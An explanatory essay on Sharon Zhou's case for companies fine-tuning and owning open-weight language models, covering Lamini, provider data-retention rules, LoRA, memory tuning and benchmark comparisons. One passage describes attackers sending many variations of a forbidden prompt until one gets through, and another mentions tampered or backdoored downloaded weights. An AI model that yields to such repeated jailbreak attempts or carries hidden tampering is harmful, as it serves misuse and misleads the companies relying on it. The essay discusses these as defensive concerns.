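# Sharon Zhou's case for open AI models and against concentration in AI

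## Who Sharon Zhou is and what she argued

Sharon Zhou is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded Lamini, a company whose software let businesses train language models on their own data. A language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then produces new text. Between 2023 and early 2025, Zhou argued that any company should be able to have its own model, usually built on one that anyone could download. The alternative was to rent access to a model on another firm's servers.

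Her case is part of a wider dispute about whether developers should release capable models or keep them private. Advocates of release often say that it stops a few firms from controlling AI. Zhou said surprisingly little about this. She mainly argued that companies should own their models, and she valued open models because they made that possible. The hope that many such companies would reduce the control of a few laboratories is mostly an inference from what she wrote.

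### Career and company

Zhou studied computer science and classics at Harvard and worked as a product manager at Google before earning a doctorate at Stanford under Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. She then taught at Stanford, as adjunct faculty according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*, and led a generative AI research group. According to Turing Fest's conference biography, *Sharon Zhou*, the group had more than 50 people, and her online courses on Coursera have reached millions of professionals. One of those courses teaches the technique that Lamini later sold.

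She started Lamini in 2022 with Greg Diamos, a former software architect at the chip company Nvidia and a co-founder of MLPerf, a consortium that sets benchmarks for AI hardware and software. Diamos explained the product in a late-2023 podcast, Brave's *Building Your Own LLM* (an LLM is a large language model), using the example of an adhesives maker. Over the years, such a firm accumulates documents containing its patents and its knowledge of which materials bond to which. Lamini would train a model on all of them so that people could ask it questions.

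In May 2024 Lamini announced that it had raised $25 million over two rounds. SiliconANGLE's *Lamini raises $25M for its AI development and inference platform* (2024) reported that the investors included Ng, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy and the venture arm of AMD, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia.

It is unclear exactly when Lamini closed. Diamos left in 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile. Zhou later announced on X that she and several employees were joining AMD, where she became a vice president of AI. She moved on or about 11 June 2025, since CRN places the announcement on the Wednesday before an AMD event that AMD (2025) dates to 12 June. An AMD spokesperson told CRN that this was strictly a hiring and not an acquisition. Neither Zhou nor AMD said what would happen to Lamini. Her biography for an April 2026 conference, HumanX's *Sharon Zhou*, describes her role at Lamini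 in the past tense but doesn't say when the company closed. Mistral AI's *Lamini* (2026), a customer profile on the French developer's site, is dated 24 April 2026 and still lists Zhou as chief executive, but her remarks in it must be older, since she had been at AMD for ten months by then.

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A base model is a general model that hasn't yet been adapted to a task. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, shows why adapting is needed. When asked a question, it might produce another question, because it had learned to continue text rather than to answer.

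Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights or, in less computationally demanding versions such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small add-on without changing the original weights. Retrieval involves no training. Software searches a collection of documents and places what it finds in the model's prompt. Diamos's example was Sam Altman's removal as head of OpenAI in November 2023. ChatGPT probably had no information about it at the time, but a retrieval system could find a news article and supply the text. SiliconANGLE's report on the funding round mistakenly describes retrieval as a kind of fine-tuning. The distinction matters for Zhou's case because retrieval works with a model that a company only rents, while fine-tuning produces new weights that somebody has to own.

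The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access as a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. When Meta announced an open-weight release in August 2026, Fortune (2026) explained that anyone would be able to download, inspect and modify the trained parameters. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with enough code, information about the training data and legal rights for outsiders to study, change and share it. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, thinks there is a wide gap between open-weight and open-source models. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" because users still cannot see what the model learned from or why it behaves as it does.

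Few people kept to this distinction when Zhou was making her case. Goldman (2024), in *Open-source AI is booming, but OpenAI’s GPT-4 is still the big winner*, applied "open-source" to models with public code "and sometimes the model weights and training methods". Zhou used the word just as loosely for Meta's Llama and for models from Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, all of which are open-weight. This hardly weakens her argument, because a company that wants to fine-tune a model and run it in-house needs the weights and a suitable licence, but can mostly do without the training data.

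### The launch of April 2023

Lamini introduced itself publicly on 28 April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared. In its launch post, it promised all developers, not only specialists, "the superpowers that took the world from GPT-3 to ChatGPT". Lamini argued that anyone can improve a prompt in seconds, but the gains run out within hours, and a prompt holds only a small fraction of the data in a company's data warehouse. Fine-tuning can use far more of that data, but each round took specialists months. On this account, base models were already plentiful, but the skill to fine-tune them was scarce. OpenAI had needed an expert team and months of work to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, although the base model had been around for years.

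Lamini's answer was a recipe of five steps:

1. Try different prompts on several existing models.
2. Build a large set of example instructions with good responses, around 50,000 of them.
3. Fine-tune a base model on that set.
4. Train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model toward answers that people rate highly.
5. Deploy the result to the company's cloud.

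Lamini's release that day covered part of this, mainly through a generator for the second step. A developer supplied about 100 examples, one model wrote new instructions resembling them, and a second model wrote the responses, producing more than 50,000 pairs. The first model was Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the second was Dolly, from the data company Databricks. Both were openly available. Lamini credited the idea to Alpaca, a Stanford project. Lamini also ran the whole procedure once, generating 70,000 instructions, filtering out the poor ones and fine-tuning Pythia on the remaining 37,000. It published the resulting model under a licence that allowed commercial use.

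The launch showed that the pipeline worked from end to end, but not that the product was good. Lamini told developers they could train models "as good as ChatGPT", but it published no comparison between ChatGPT and its own Pythia model, and customers still had to sign up for early access to the training software.

Lamini's stated reason for building on open models was practical rather than principled. The company said that OpenAI's models did better on average at generating the data. But OpenAI's licence restricted commercial use of that data for training models similar to ChatGPT, so Lamini made open models the default. Developers could switch to OpenAI's models by changing one line of code, and Lamini recommended OpenAI's fine-tuning service as "a great starting point".

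### The argument, link by link

Zhou never set out her case as a single argument. Its parts do fit together, and they make a chain of five links:

1. A capable base model is available to anyone. Zhou put this most strongly at New Year 2025. As Zhou, in *AI in 2025*, had it, open models had "reached the frontier" and closed the gap with the best closed ones.
2. A company has data that the base model has never seen. She told an interviewer in SiliconANGLE's *AI is at an inflection point* (2023) that the leaders would be "those with the best data".
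3. Ordinary developers can do the training. Zhou (2023), in *Using Lamini to train your own LLM on your Databricks data*, a guest post on the Databricks blog, offered customers their own model with "no team of AI researchers".
4. The company controls the model that results. In the New Year post she wrote that the weights would be "owned by the enterprise and governed like their data".
5. As more companies do this, business as a whole depends less on a few laboratories.

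She stated the first four outright. The fifth is an inference from only a few remarks. In the New Year post she predicted that millions of developers, and not just "a thousand AI researchers", would have the tools for steering open models. This prediction is about who gets to shape models, which is close to a claim about power. In November 2023 she was a podcast guest, and the host, in *GenAI and the power of LLMs* (Sharlin, 2023), summarized one of her aims in his own words as access for companies of every size, not only those with huge budgets. When Lamini announced its funding in 2024, it promised to reduce customers' reliance on any single vendor of computing hardware, but that promise concerns chips, not AI laboratories.

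In her signed posts and the published transcript of her 2025 interview, Zhou does not argue against concentration in AI as directly as some others have. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Landay warned that a few firms would decide who gets access and at what price.

Openness matters at the fourth link in Zhou's argument. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI keeps the new weights, and the customer is still renting, though the product is better. To hold the weights, a company must either train a model from scratch, which very few can afford, or start from an open-weight one. Zhou's demand for ownership therefore leads to open models in practice, even though Lamini's software also worked with closed ones.

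She also addressed the worry that a company would merely swap dependence on OpenAI for dependence on Meta. In theCUBE's interview *Exploring AI Innovations at the AI Agent Conference 2025* (2025), she advised companies to build systems that let them switch models quickly. Once a company has trained a model on its own data, she said, it matters little whether it started with Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek, provided the models are of the same generation. If that is right, no single supplier of base models has much power over its users. But users still need someone with the money to train new generations of models and the willingness to keep publishing them.

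The step from the fourth link to the fifth assumes that many companies will train their own models and use them instead of rented ones, not just alongside them. In 2023, closed models held 80 to 90 percent of the market, most of it OpenAI's, according to a survey by the venture capital firm a16z that Goldman cites. For 2025, Zhou expected companies to combine the two kinds of model rather than replace one with the other. In this "hybrid intelligence", a company keeps a portfolio of models, some hosted by the big providers and some on its own machines. Such a company has more bargaining power than one with a single supplier, but it still pays the large laboratories.

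### The record of her statements, and her stake in them

Zhou's public statements in these years were mostly about how to train models, though openness came up along the way. Interviews make up the largest group. She appeared twice on the podcast of Matt Turck, an investor at FirstMark, in FirstMark's *Lamini CEO on the Battle Between Prompting & Fine-Tuning* (2023) and The MAD Podcast's *Making AI Work* (2024). She also joined Diamos for The Data Exchange's *Software Meets Hardware* (2024). The only talk in the list whose stated subject is openness is Meta's *Create AI with Expertise and Memory with Lamini* (2024). According to Meta's description, she explored how Llama's open approach was changing the industry.

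| Date | Kind | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2023 | Company post | Lamini | Launch; training made easy for any developer |
| Mid-2023 | Signed guest post | Zhou | Why and how to train one's own model |
| 21 July 2023 | Interview | SiliconANGLE | A model for every company, on its own data |
| 1 November 2023 | Podcast | Sharlin | Fine-tuning; access for smaller budgets |
| 8 November 2023 | Podcast | FirstMark | Prompting against fine-tuning |
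| 8 February 2024 | Podcast, with Diamos | The Data Exchange | Running language models on AMD chips |
| May 2024 | Company post | Lamini | Funding; models developed in-house |
| 25 July 2024 | Podcast | The MAD Podcast | The AI market, memory tuning, agents |
| 17 October 2024 | Talk | Meta | Llama's open approach |
| New Year 2025 | Signed post | Zhou | Forecasts, including open against closed models |
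| 2025, before June | Interview | theCUBE | Open models trained on private data |
| June 2025 | Post on X | CRN | Her move to AMD |

Zhou had a financial interest in persuading people. Lamini sold software licences to companies that wanted to tune models themselves, so anyone she persuaded was a possible customer. The guest post ran on Databricks's blog, the talk on a Meta site and the customer profile on Mistral's site. All three companies had their own interest in the argument, since they publish open models and Lamini counted them as partners. These interests don't make her wrong, but they mean that her statements, while good evidence of what she argued, are weak evidence that it is true.

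Lamini's business may also explain the form of Zhou's argument. The company could charge for ownership and customisation, but not for spreading power more widely across the industry. Its software also worked with both OpenAI's models and open ones.

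## Data privacy and control

Zhou made her fullest case for privacy in a mid-2023 guest post for Databricks. She told the company's customers that models such as GPT-4 had been trained almost entirely on other people's data. The customers couldn't fix this by handing over their own data, because it was proprietary. She then gave nine reasons for them to train their own model: better performance, data privacy, cost, latency (how long an answer takes), uptime, ownership, flexibility, bias, and content control.

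Five of the nine are about privacy or control. Under data privacy, the company keeps everything on its own infrastructure. Under uptime, its own staff run the servers. Zhou put the uptime of even the best services below 99 percent, which would mean more than three and a half days of outages a year, but she gave no source. Flexibility is the freedom to choose among providers and open models. Content control means the company picks the training data and can keep out unlicensed or inappropriate material. Ownership here means only that the company's own engineers build and refresh the model, without new specialists or outside consultants. Zhou later claimed, in the New Year 2025 post, that the company should own the weights.

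### Three separate fears

The post does not separate three worries that have different remedies. The first is a breach, in which someone steals text that a third party holds. Lamini's *How to specialize general LLMs to private data*, published on 15 June 2023, called this "a real threat to your business's core IP". The second is that a provider trains on the company's data, or on "derivatives of it", and then sells the improved model to the company's rivals. Zhou's third worry is that a provider releases a new version of a model and a product that depended on the old one stops working.

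Keeping data in fewer places makes a breach less likely, and a contract can forbid training on that data. But only someone who controls which version of the model is running can prevent an unwanted update.

### One query, three arrangements

A chemist at the adhesives maker in Diamos's example might ask a model whether an unpatented formula will bond to a certain plastic, and include the formula in the question. Where the model runs determines who handles that question.

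| | Closed model, its maker's service | Closed model, cloud platform | Open-weight model, private deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who processes the text | The model's maker | The cloud company | The adhesives firm |
| Who can keep logs | The maker, within the contract | The cloud company, sometimes because the maker requires it | The firm |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | The maker | The maker or the cloud company | The firm |
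| Who must secure it | The maker; the firm guards its account | The cloud company; the firm guards its account and settings | The firm, with the cloud company if it rents the machines |

In the first arrangement, the formula is encrypted on its way to the maker's machines, but they have to decrypt it to compute an answer. Whether the maker then keeps the text depends on the contract and the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default doesn't store what developers send to most of its Claude models, or the answers. For its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and its relatives, it keeps that text for 30 days. If its safety systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

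Anthropic says it retains the text because some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says its staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in cases such as a safety flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

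By default, OpenAI keeps developers' conversations for no more than 30 days, except for safety purposes, according to *Data Retention and Conversation Storage Practices*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Eligible customers can get zero retention. Even for them, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report them, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

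In the second arrangement, the customer doesn't hold the model, although people often describe it as running a closed model in the customer's own cloud. Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, offers models from many developers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs these models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The chemist's formula would therefore reach AWS but not Anthropic.

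That changed briefly in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. The setting went live the same minute as the model, so customers' security teams had no warning. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had thrown away Bedrock's main value, its role as a neutral party between companies and model makers.

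The rule has since changed again. Under AWS's *Data retention*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2 of November 2026, AWS itself keeps the text for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not pass it to Anthropic. A customer who forbids retention gets an error message instead of an answer. But Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still provide for Anthropic to process data from these models when customers reach them through a cloud platform. Customers' protection therefore now seems to depend more on how AWS runs the service than on any limit in Anthropic's contract.

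In the third arrangement, the question goes from the chemist's computer to a server that the firm controls. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, an opinion piece for the Atlantic Council, uses DeepSeek to show the difference. In 2025 a German data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app was unlawfully sending users' data to China. Ferrari points out that an open model running on a company's own hardware doesn't send data anywhere.

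How private the data stayed depended on where the model ran. Zhou's instructions placed the model in a virtual private cloud, a walled-off area inside a cloud company's data centres, beside data that the customer already kept there. Under this arrangement the AI laboratory no longer handles the data, but the cloud company still does. Only running the model on the firm's own premises removes both, and Lamini offered that too. On an early price list, Lamini hosted the model itself under the $99-a-month plan, and it listed private hosting and the right to export the weights only under the plan for large customers. A small firm on the $99 plan was therefore still sending its data to a third party, Lamini.

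### What a contract can and cannot promise

A skeptic could reply that a company worried about its data doesn't need its own model if it has a good contract. This reply is strong on training. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. OpenAI also promises that only the customer can use its custom model. If the providers keep these promises, Zhou's fear of training a rival's model largely disappears.

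Ferrari reports that in July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, revived that fear in a broader form, arguing that the buyer of a closed model gives up both money and the knowledge it must reveal to make the model useful. Training on that knowledge would breach Anthropic's terms, so the argument is weaker than it sounds against a business contract of this kind. It is stronger where a contract doesn't cover an issue, such as what a provider may learn from patterns of use. Microsoft also sells infrastructure on which companies can run open models.

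Large customers have won concessions on storage as well. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced a similar plan in September. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the monitoring records can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers after many found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, though Anthropic may withdraw this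 arrangement, according to its *Covered Models*.

Private agreements give less protection against courts. A 2025 court order required OpenAI to preserve records. On 5 January 2026, a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring the company to give news organisations and other copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported that OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of such logs. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs of the model's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

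These orders may look like stronger evidence for Zhou's case than they are. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* noted that the 20 million conversations came from consumers, and a provider can't hand over conversations it hasn't stored. However, Anthropic's zero-retention agreements make an exception for anything the law requires it to keep. A court can also demand logs from a firm with a private model, but the firm would receive that order itself and could contest it, whereas OpenAI's users had to rely on OpenAI to object.

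Contracts offer the least protection against Zhou's third fear, losing a working model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Bedrock customers lost access too, because Anthropic asked AWS to revoke it. The models came back on 1 July.

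Customers had little recourse. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a service that it reasonably believes the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. Anthropic may also end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Its other models kept working, so a company that had kept an older one in reserve could switch to it. A firm running downloaded weights would not have needed to switch. This episode supports Zhou's argument better than anything in her post, where she worried only about updates.

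### The burden of running it oneself

Private deployment makes the customer responsible for security. Zhou's short instructions were to create a server with a graphics processor, install the drivers and Lamini's software, start it, and open a network port so that others in the company could reach it. Her example was port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web traffic. The customer still had to decide who could connect, add encryption, install security updates and watch for intruders. OpenAI, by comparison, advertises encryption, outside audits and a security team on call around the clock.

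Zhou gave no figures on breaches at AI providers, so she didn't establish that a typical company would be safer on its own. A bank with a large security department might be safer, but a small adhesives maker might well be worse off, even with one less outside party to worry about.

### Problems that remain inside the wall

A private model can leak the documents it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce text like those documents, and sometimes the model repeats a passage word for word. Bloomberg Law reported that the 88 million logs date from before OpenAI began blocking the reproduction of protected books and news articles. Those passages came from general training, not from fine-tuning on a company's files, but a model can memorise text in either case.

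This matters for the uses Zhou had in mind, such as customers getting answers from a model with access to "all of your documentation". If the adhesives maker trained such a model on its formulas, a customer might extract one by asking the right question, even if the server had never sent any data to an AI laboratory. Retrieval is easier to control, because the software can check whether a person may open a document before it puts the text into the prompt. Weights have no such permissions, and deleting a file from the company's records doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Zhou's later promise that weights would be "governed like their data" is therefore too strong. A company can reduce the risk by training separate models for separate groups of users, which Lamini's software allowed, or by keeping its most sensitive documents out of training.

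The downloaded weights may also be unsafe. Before a model reaches a company, other people may have copied it, fine-tuned it or quantized it (stored its numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller machines). Ferrari warns that someone could tamper with the weights at any stage, and that nobody tracks which models a model was derived from. He gives no example of a company harmed this way. A company can check that its file matches the one the developer published, but that won't reveal a flaw the developer put there. Testing can help. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them on its own servers, and found security weaknesses and embedded censorship. Because the weights were open, it could run those tests without going through DeepSeek.

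A company chooses the data for its own fine-tuning, but it also inherits the base model's earlier training, and the data used there is harder to establish. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, disclosed that training for its open-weight model Inkling drew partly on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that builds on Inkling therefore inherits some of the uncertainty about Kimi's training data. Zhou partly conceded the point when she advised companies to pick base models whose developers disclosed more about the data.

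A closed model can even be the safer choice on licensing. Anthropic agrees to defend paying customers against claims that their use of its models infringes intellectual property, including claims about the data it trained on. Inkling is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software as is, without warranty.

### Which claims need open weights

A vendor can install a closed model on the customer's own machines while, as Ferrari observes, still owning the model. This would keep the chemist's formula inside the firm as well as an open-weight model would, so Zhou's privacy claim requires private deployment but not open weights. The same is true of uptime if the aim is to have the firm's own staff run the servers, though it is unclear whether they would achieve better uptime than a large provider.

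Addressing Zhou's worry about training a competitor's model takes even less, only a contract that the provider honours. A company also doesn't need open weights for flexibility as she defined it in 2023, because it can switch between several rented models.

Open weights become necessary when the company wants to keep the model. A vendor can let a licence lapse or stop supporting an installed system, but it cannot take back a file that the customer lawfully downloaded under a permanent licence. Owning the fine-tuned weights also requires an open-weight base model, unless the company can train one from scratch. The claims about ownership and protection from unwanted changes therefore depend on open weights, and the events of June 2026 make unwanted changes a practical concern.

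Open weights alone don't give a company full content control. They let it add training data it chooses, but to know what the base model learned from, the company needs a model that is open source in the strict sense, or at least a developer willing to describe the data.

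## Whether a customised open model can compete with a frontier lab's

Owning a model does a company little good if it could rent a much better one from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models of its time. In July 2023 Zhou argued that nobody had to choose between owning a model and using a powerful one. She told SiliconANGLE that Lamini would let everyone have "their own LLM, just as powerful as those models on their own data". By "those models" she seems to have meant ChatGPT and similar models.

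Read narrowly, her claim is that a company's model matches ChatGPT at that company's own routine work. If the adhesives maker wants to sort customer complaints into 40 categories, it can test this by running both models on old complaints and counting the mistakes. The broader reading is that the company's model also matches ChatGPT at jobs nobody had in mind when choosing the training data, such as working out why a new glue fails in the cold.

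The evidence for the narrow claim is now fairly good, though the best of it doesn't come from Lamini. Whether the broad claim holds for a company depends mostly on how good its base model already is.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During fine-tuning, software compares those probabilities with the right answer in a training example, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. After thousands of examples, the model has learned the company's vocabulary, formats and rules.

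Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training only a small correction. The weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The 8 is the rank, which the engineer chooses. Full fine-tuning would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Afterwards the engineer can add BA into W, and the model answers as fast as before.

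A correction of rank 8 can change the matrix in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such directions, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3.

The savings are easy to overstate. In a lecture, *Finetuning, PEFT, & Memory Tuning*, Zhou said such techniques had cut the cost of fine-tuning by a factor of about 10,000, but that is how much Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters in GPT-3. Training used about a third as much memory and ran about a third faster. The larger gain was in storage. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, which helps a company that wants a separate model for each department.

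Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the correction could hold. The experiments used Llama and Qwen models, with ranks from 1 to 512. Zhou was promising companies a model that had absorbed "gigabytes or terabytes" of their data, which might be more than a single small correction could hold.

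### Three questions about Lamini

In her mid-2023 post for Databricks, Zhou presented "a private LLM that outperforms ChatGPT". Lamini had trained it on its own engineering documentation. She compared it with ChatGPT plus retrieval on three questions:

- **Does Lamini restrict the types of data it accepts?** ChatGPT wrongly answered that Lamini could combine text with images or audio. Lamini's model answered that there were restrictions, but didn't name any.
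- **Does Lamini support real-time inference, meaning answers on demand?** ChatGPT wrongly answered no. Lamini's model correctly answered yes, then added that the model could be "updated in real-time", which is a different thing.
- **Why are strawberries pink?** ChatGPT answered that it didn't know. Lamini's model steered the user back to Lamini, which a line of instructions in ChatGPT's prompt could probably have achieved too.

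Lamini's model did better on the first two, but Lamini was the seller, chose the questions and published no larger test. Zhou blamed ChatGPT's errors on the fact that it had read less than 1 percent of the documentation. The errors may therefore reflect this particular retrieval system more than retrieval in general. She also wrote that customers had preferred their Lamini-trained model to ChatGPT with retrieval in a blind test, but gave no numbers.

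That August, Zhou and Andrew Ng released a free course on fine-tuning. Lamini's announcement, *Finetuning LLMs with our CEO Sharon Zhou & Andrew Ng* (2023), listed "stopping hallucinations" among the benefits. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Within a year the company had changed its position. In 2024 it called the usual kind of fine-tuning "the wrong tool for the job" when a company needs exact facts, and offered a new method called memory tuning.

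### Memory tuning

*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. All twelve authors, including Zhou and Diamos, worked at Lamini.

Developers usually train a general model on each piece of data about once, aiming for a low average error. The error on each token is its loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Li and colleagues put the final loss of one Llama 2 model at about 1.75, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17 percent. That is good enough for ordinary prose, where several words would do, but not for a date. Zhou's example was the year Dave Aguilar climbed the Golden Gate Bridge. A model may have learned that the answer is a year but still split its probability between 1981, the correct year, and 1970. Memory tuning trains the model on chosen facts repeatedly until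 the loss is close to zero and the right answer has nearly all the probability.

Li and colleagues tested whether so much repeated training would make a model worse at everything else. They took questions from two standard test sets, replaced the answers with random 32-character strings, and trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on them for about 100 passes. The models memorised the random strings almost perfectly, and their answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same.

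The published support for that second finding is thin, mainly a handful of sample answers. One example also shows that while memory tuning may fix the facts a company selects, the model can still give false answers about others. Asked how many ribs men have compared with women, a model trained on random answers put the difference at 2.3 to 3.4 extra ribs for men, and a model trained on true answers put the men's total at 14. Neither model's training included that question.

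A hundred passes are also expensive. Li and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 3 model this way would take three months on 350,000 AMD processors and $68 million of electricity. Their cheaper design, Lamini-1, freezes the base model and adds about a million small LoRA-style corrections, called memory experts. For each question, the system trains only a few of them, such as 32, and it retrieves the relevant experts again when a user later asks that question. This gives the model far more room for facts than a single correction would.

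Li and colleagues wrote that Lamini-1 could reach a new state of the art in factual recall after an hour on eight processors, but they reported no recall score for it or for any rival. Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, noted in *Getting the Facts Right* that they also didn't report how much computing ordinary fine-tuning would need for the same number of passes, so nobody could tell how much the design saved.

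### Where the 95 percent comes from

Lamini's best-known claim for memory tuning, 95 percent fewer hallucinations, isn't in the paper. It appears to come from work for one unnamed Fortune 500 company, whose analysts wanted to question a database in plain English. A model had to translate each question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. According to Lamini's *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents*, the system correctly answered 5 of the customer's 19 test questions before memory tuning and 18 (94.7 percent) afterwards.

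This was a weak test. Lamini's procedure gave examples from the test set to the programs that wrote the training data, so that the data would resemble those examples. The engineers then kept revising and retraining until the score on the same 19 questions was high enough. The questions also covered only one table of the database. Even if the 19 questions had been a fresh random sample, a score of 18 out of 19 would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 75 to 99 percent.

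Lamini compared this result with the 50 percent that the customer's own teams had reached using retrieval. No system can score exactly 50 percent on 19 questions, so that figure is either rounded or from a different test.

Lamini's figures on hallucinations are inconsistent. It announced a fall from 50 percent to 5 percent, which is a 90 percent reduction, but at the foot of the same page it promises a 95 percent reduction. Somebody probably confused 95 percent accuracy with a 95 percent improvement.

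Lamini reported other successes without describing the tests, including 100 percent accuracy at sorting documents into 900 categories. Zhou came closest to a direct comparison with frontier models in a Turing Fest talk, *From prototypes to production unlocking high value AI use cases*. She said that ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude got only 30 to 40 percent of queries right on the complicated databases of Colgate, a Lamini customer that wanted 90 percent. She didn't say how many queries Colgate had tried or how much information the models had been given about its databases. Lamini's *Memory Tuning* describes a worked example, published with Meta, that takes a similar system from 30 to 95 percent and that developers can rerun.

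### Tests by other researchers

Better support for the narrow claim came from IBM in October 2026. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) studied one task within a retrieval system: deciding whether a user's question is ambiguous and, if so, asking what the user meant. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune an open model of only 3 billion parameters on 3,509 examples. On 383 test cases, it made the right decision 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for the same model without fine-tuning and 73.1 percent for OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

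GPT-5.6 Sol was good at spotting ambiguous questions, but it also flagged about half of those that only looked ambiguous. The small model had learned which questions IBM's annotators counted as ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol got only written instructions, so the test doesn't show how it would have done with examples or fine-tuning. IBM also makes the small model. Still, companies have many jobs like this one, where the right answer depends on their own rules.

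Deep expertise is harder to add to a model. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip company Nvidia tried to turn a 49-billion-parameter open model into a specialist in fusion energy. They trained it on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on a million questions and answers. Its score on 250 questions from experts rose from about 30 to 40 out of 100. Without any special training, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.2, Thinking Machines' open model Inkling Small scored 65.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 63.2.

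The specialist improved by 18.4 points on qualitative questions but by only 4.4 on numerical ones, and it got worse on about a fifth of the questions. This counts against Zhou's statement in her lecture that fine-tuning has "no accuracy ceiling". Her claim is plausible for a list of facts that a model can memorise, but much less plausible for problems that require calculation. But the result fits her advice, in her 2025 interview with theCUBE, that the choice of base model matters little within one generation. The fusion team's base model was older and weaker than its rivals, and a great deal of training didn't make up for that.

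Radha and colleagues also tested retrieval. Access to the scientific literature raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller open model, from 34.7 to about 49. GPT-5.4 gained about one point, which could have been chance. Radha and colleagues recommended that researchers test existing models and retrieval before paying for heavy specialisation. But frontier models have probably been trained on the large public literature on fusion physics. No outside model has been trained on the adhesives maker's files, and Radha and colleagues expected specialised training to matter more for proprietary subjects.

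### Open and closed models in late 2026

If a company wants broad ability, the relevant comparison is between the best open-weight model it can download and the best closed one it can rent. If open models had reached the frontier, as Zhou claimed at New Year 2025, the two would be about equally capable. By mid-2026 the closed models were slightly ahead. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised to release its weights. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol.

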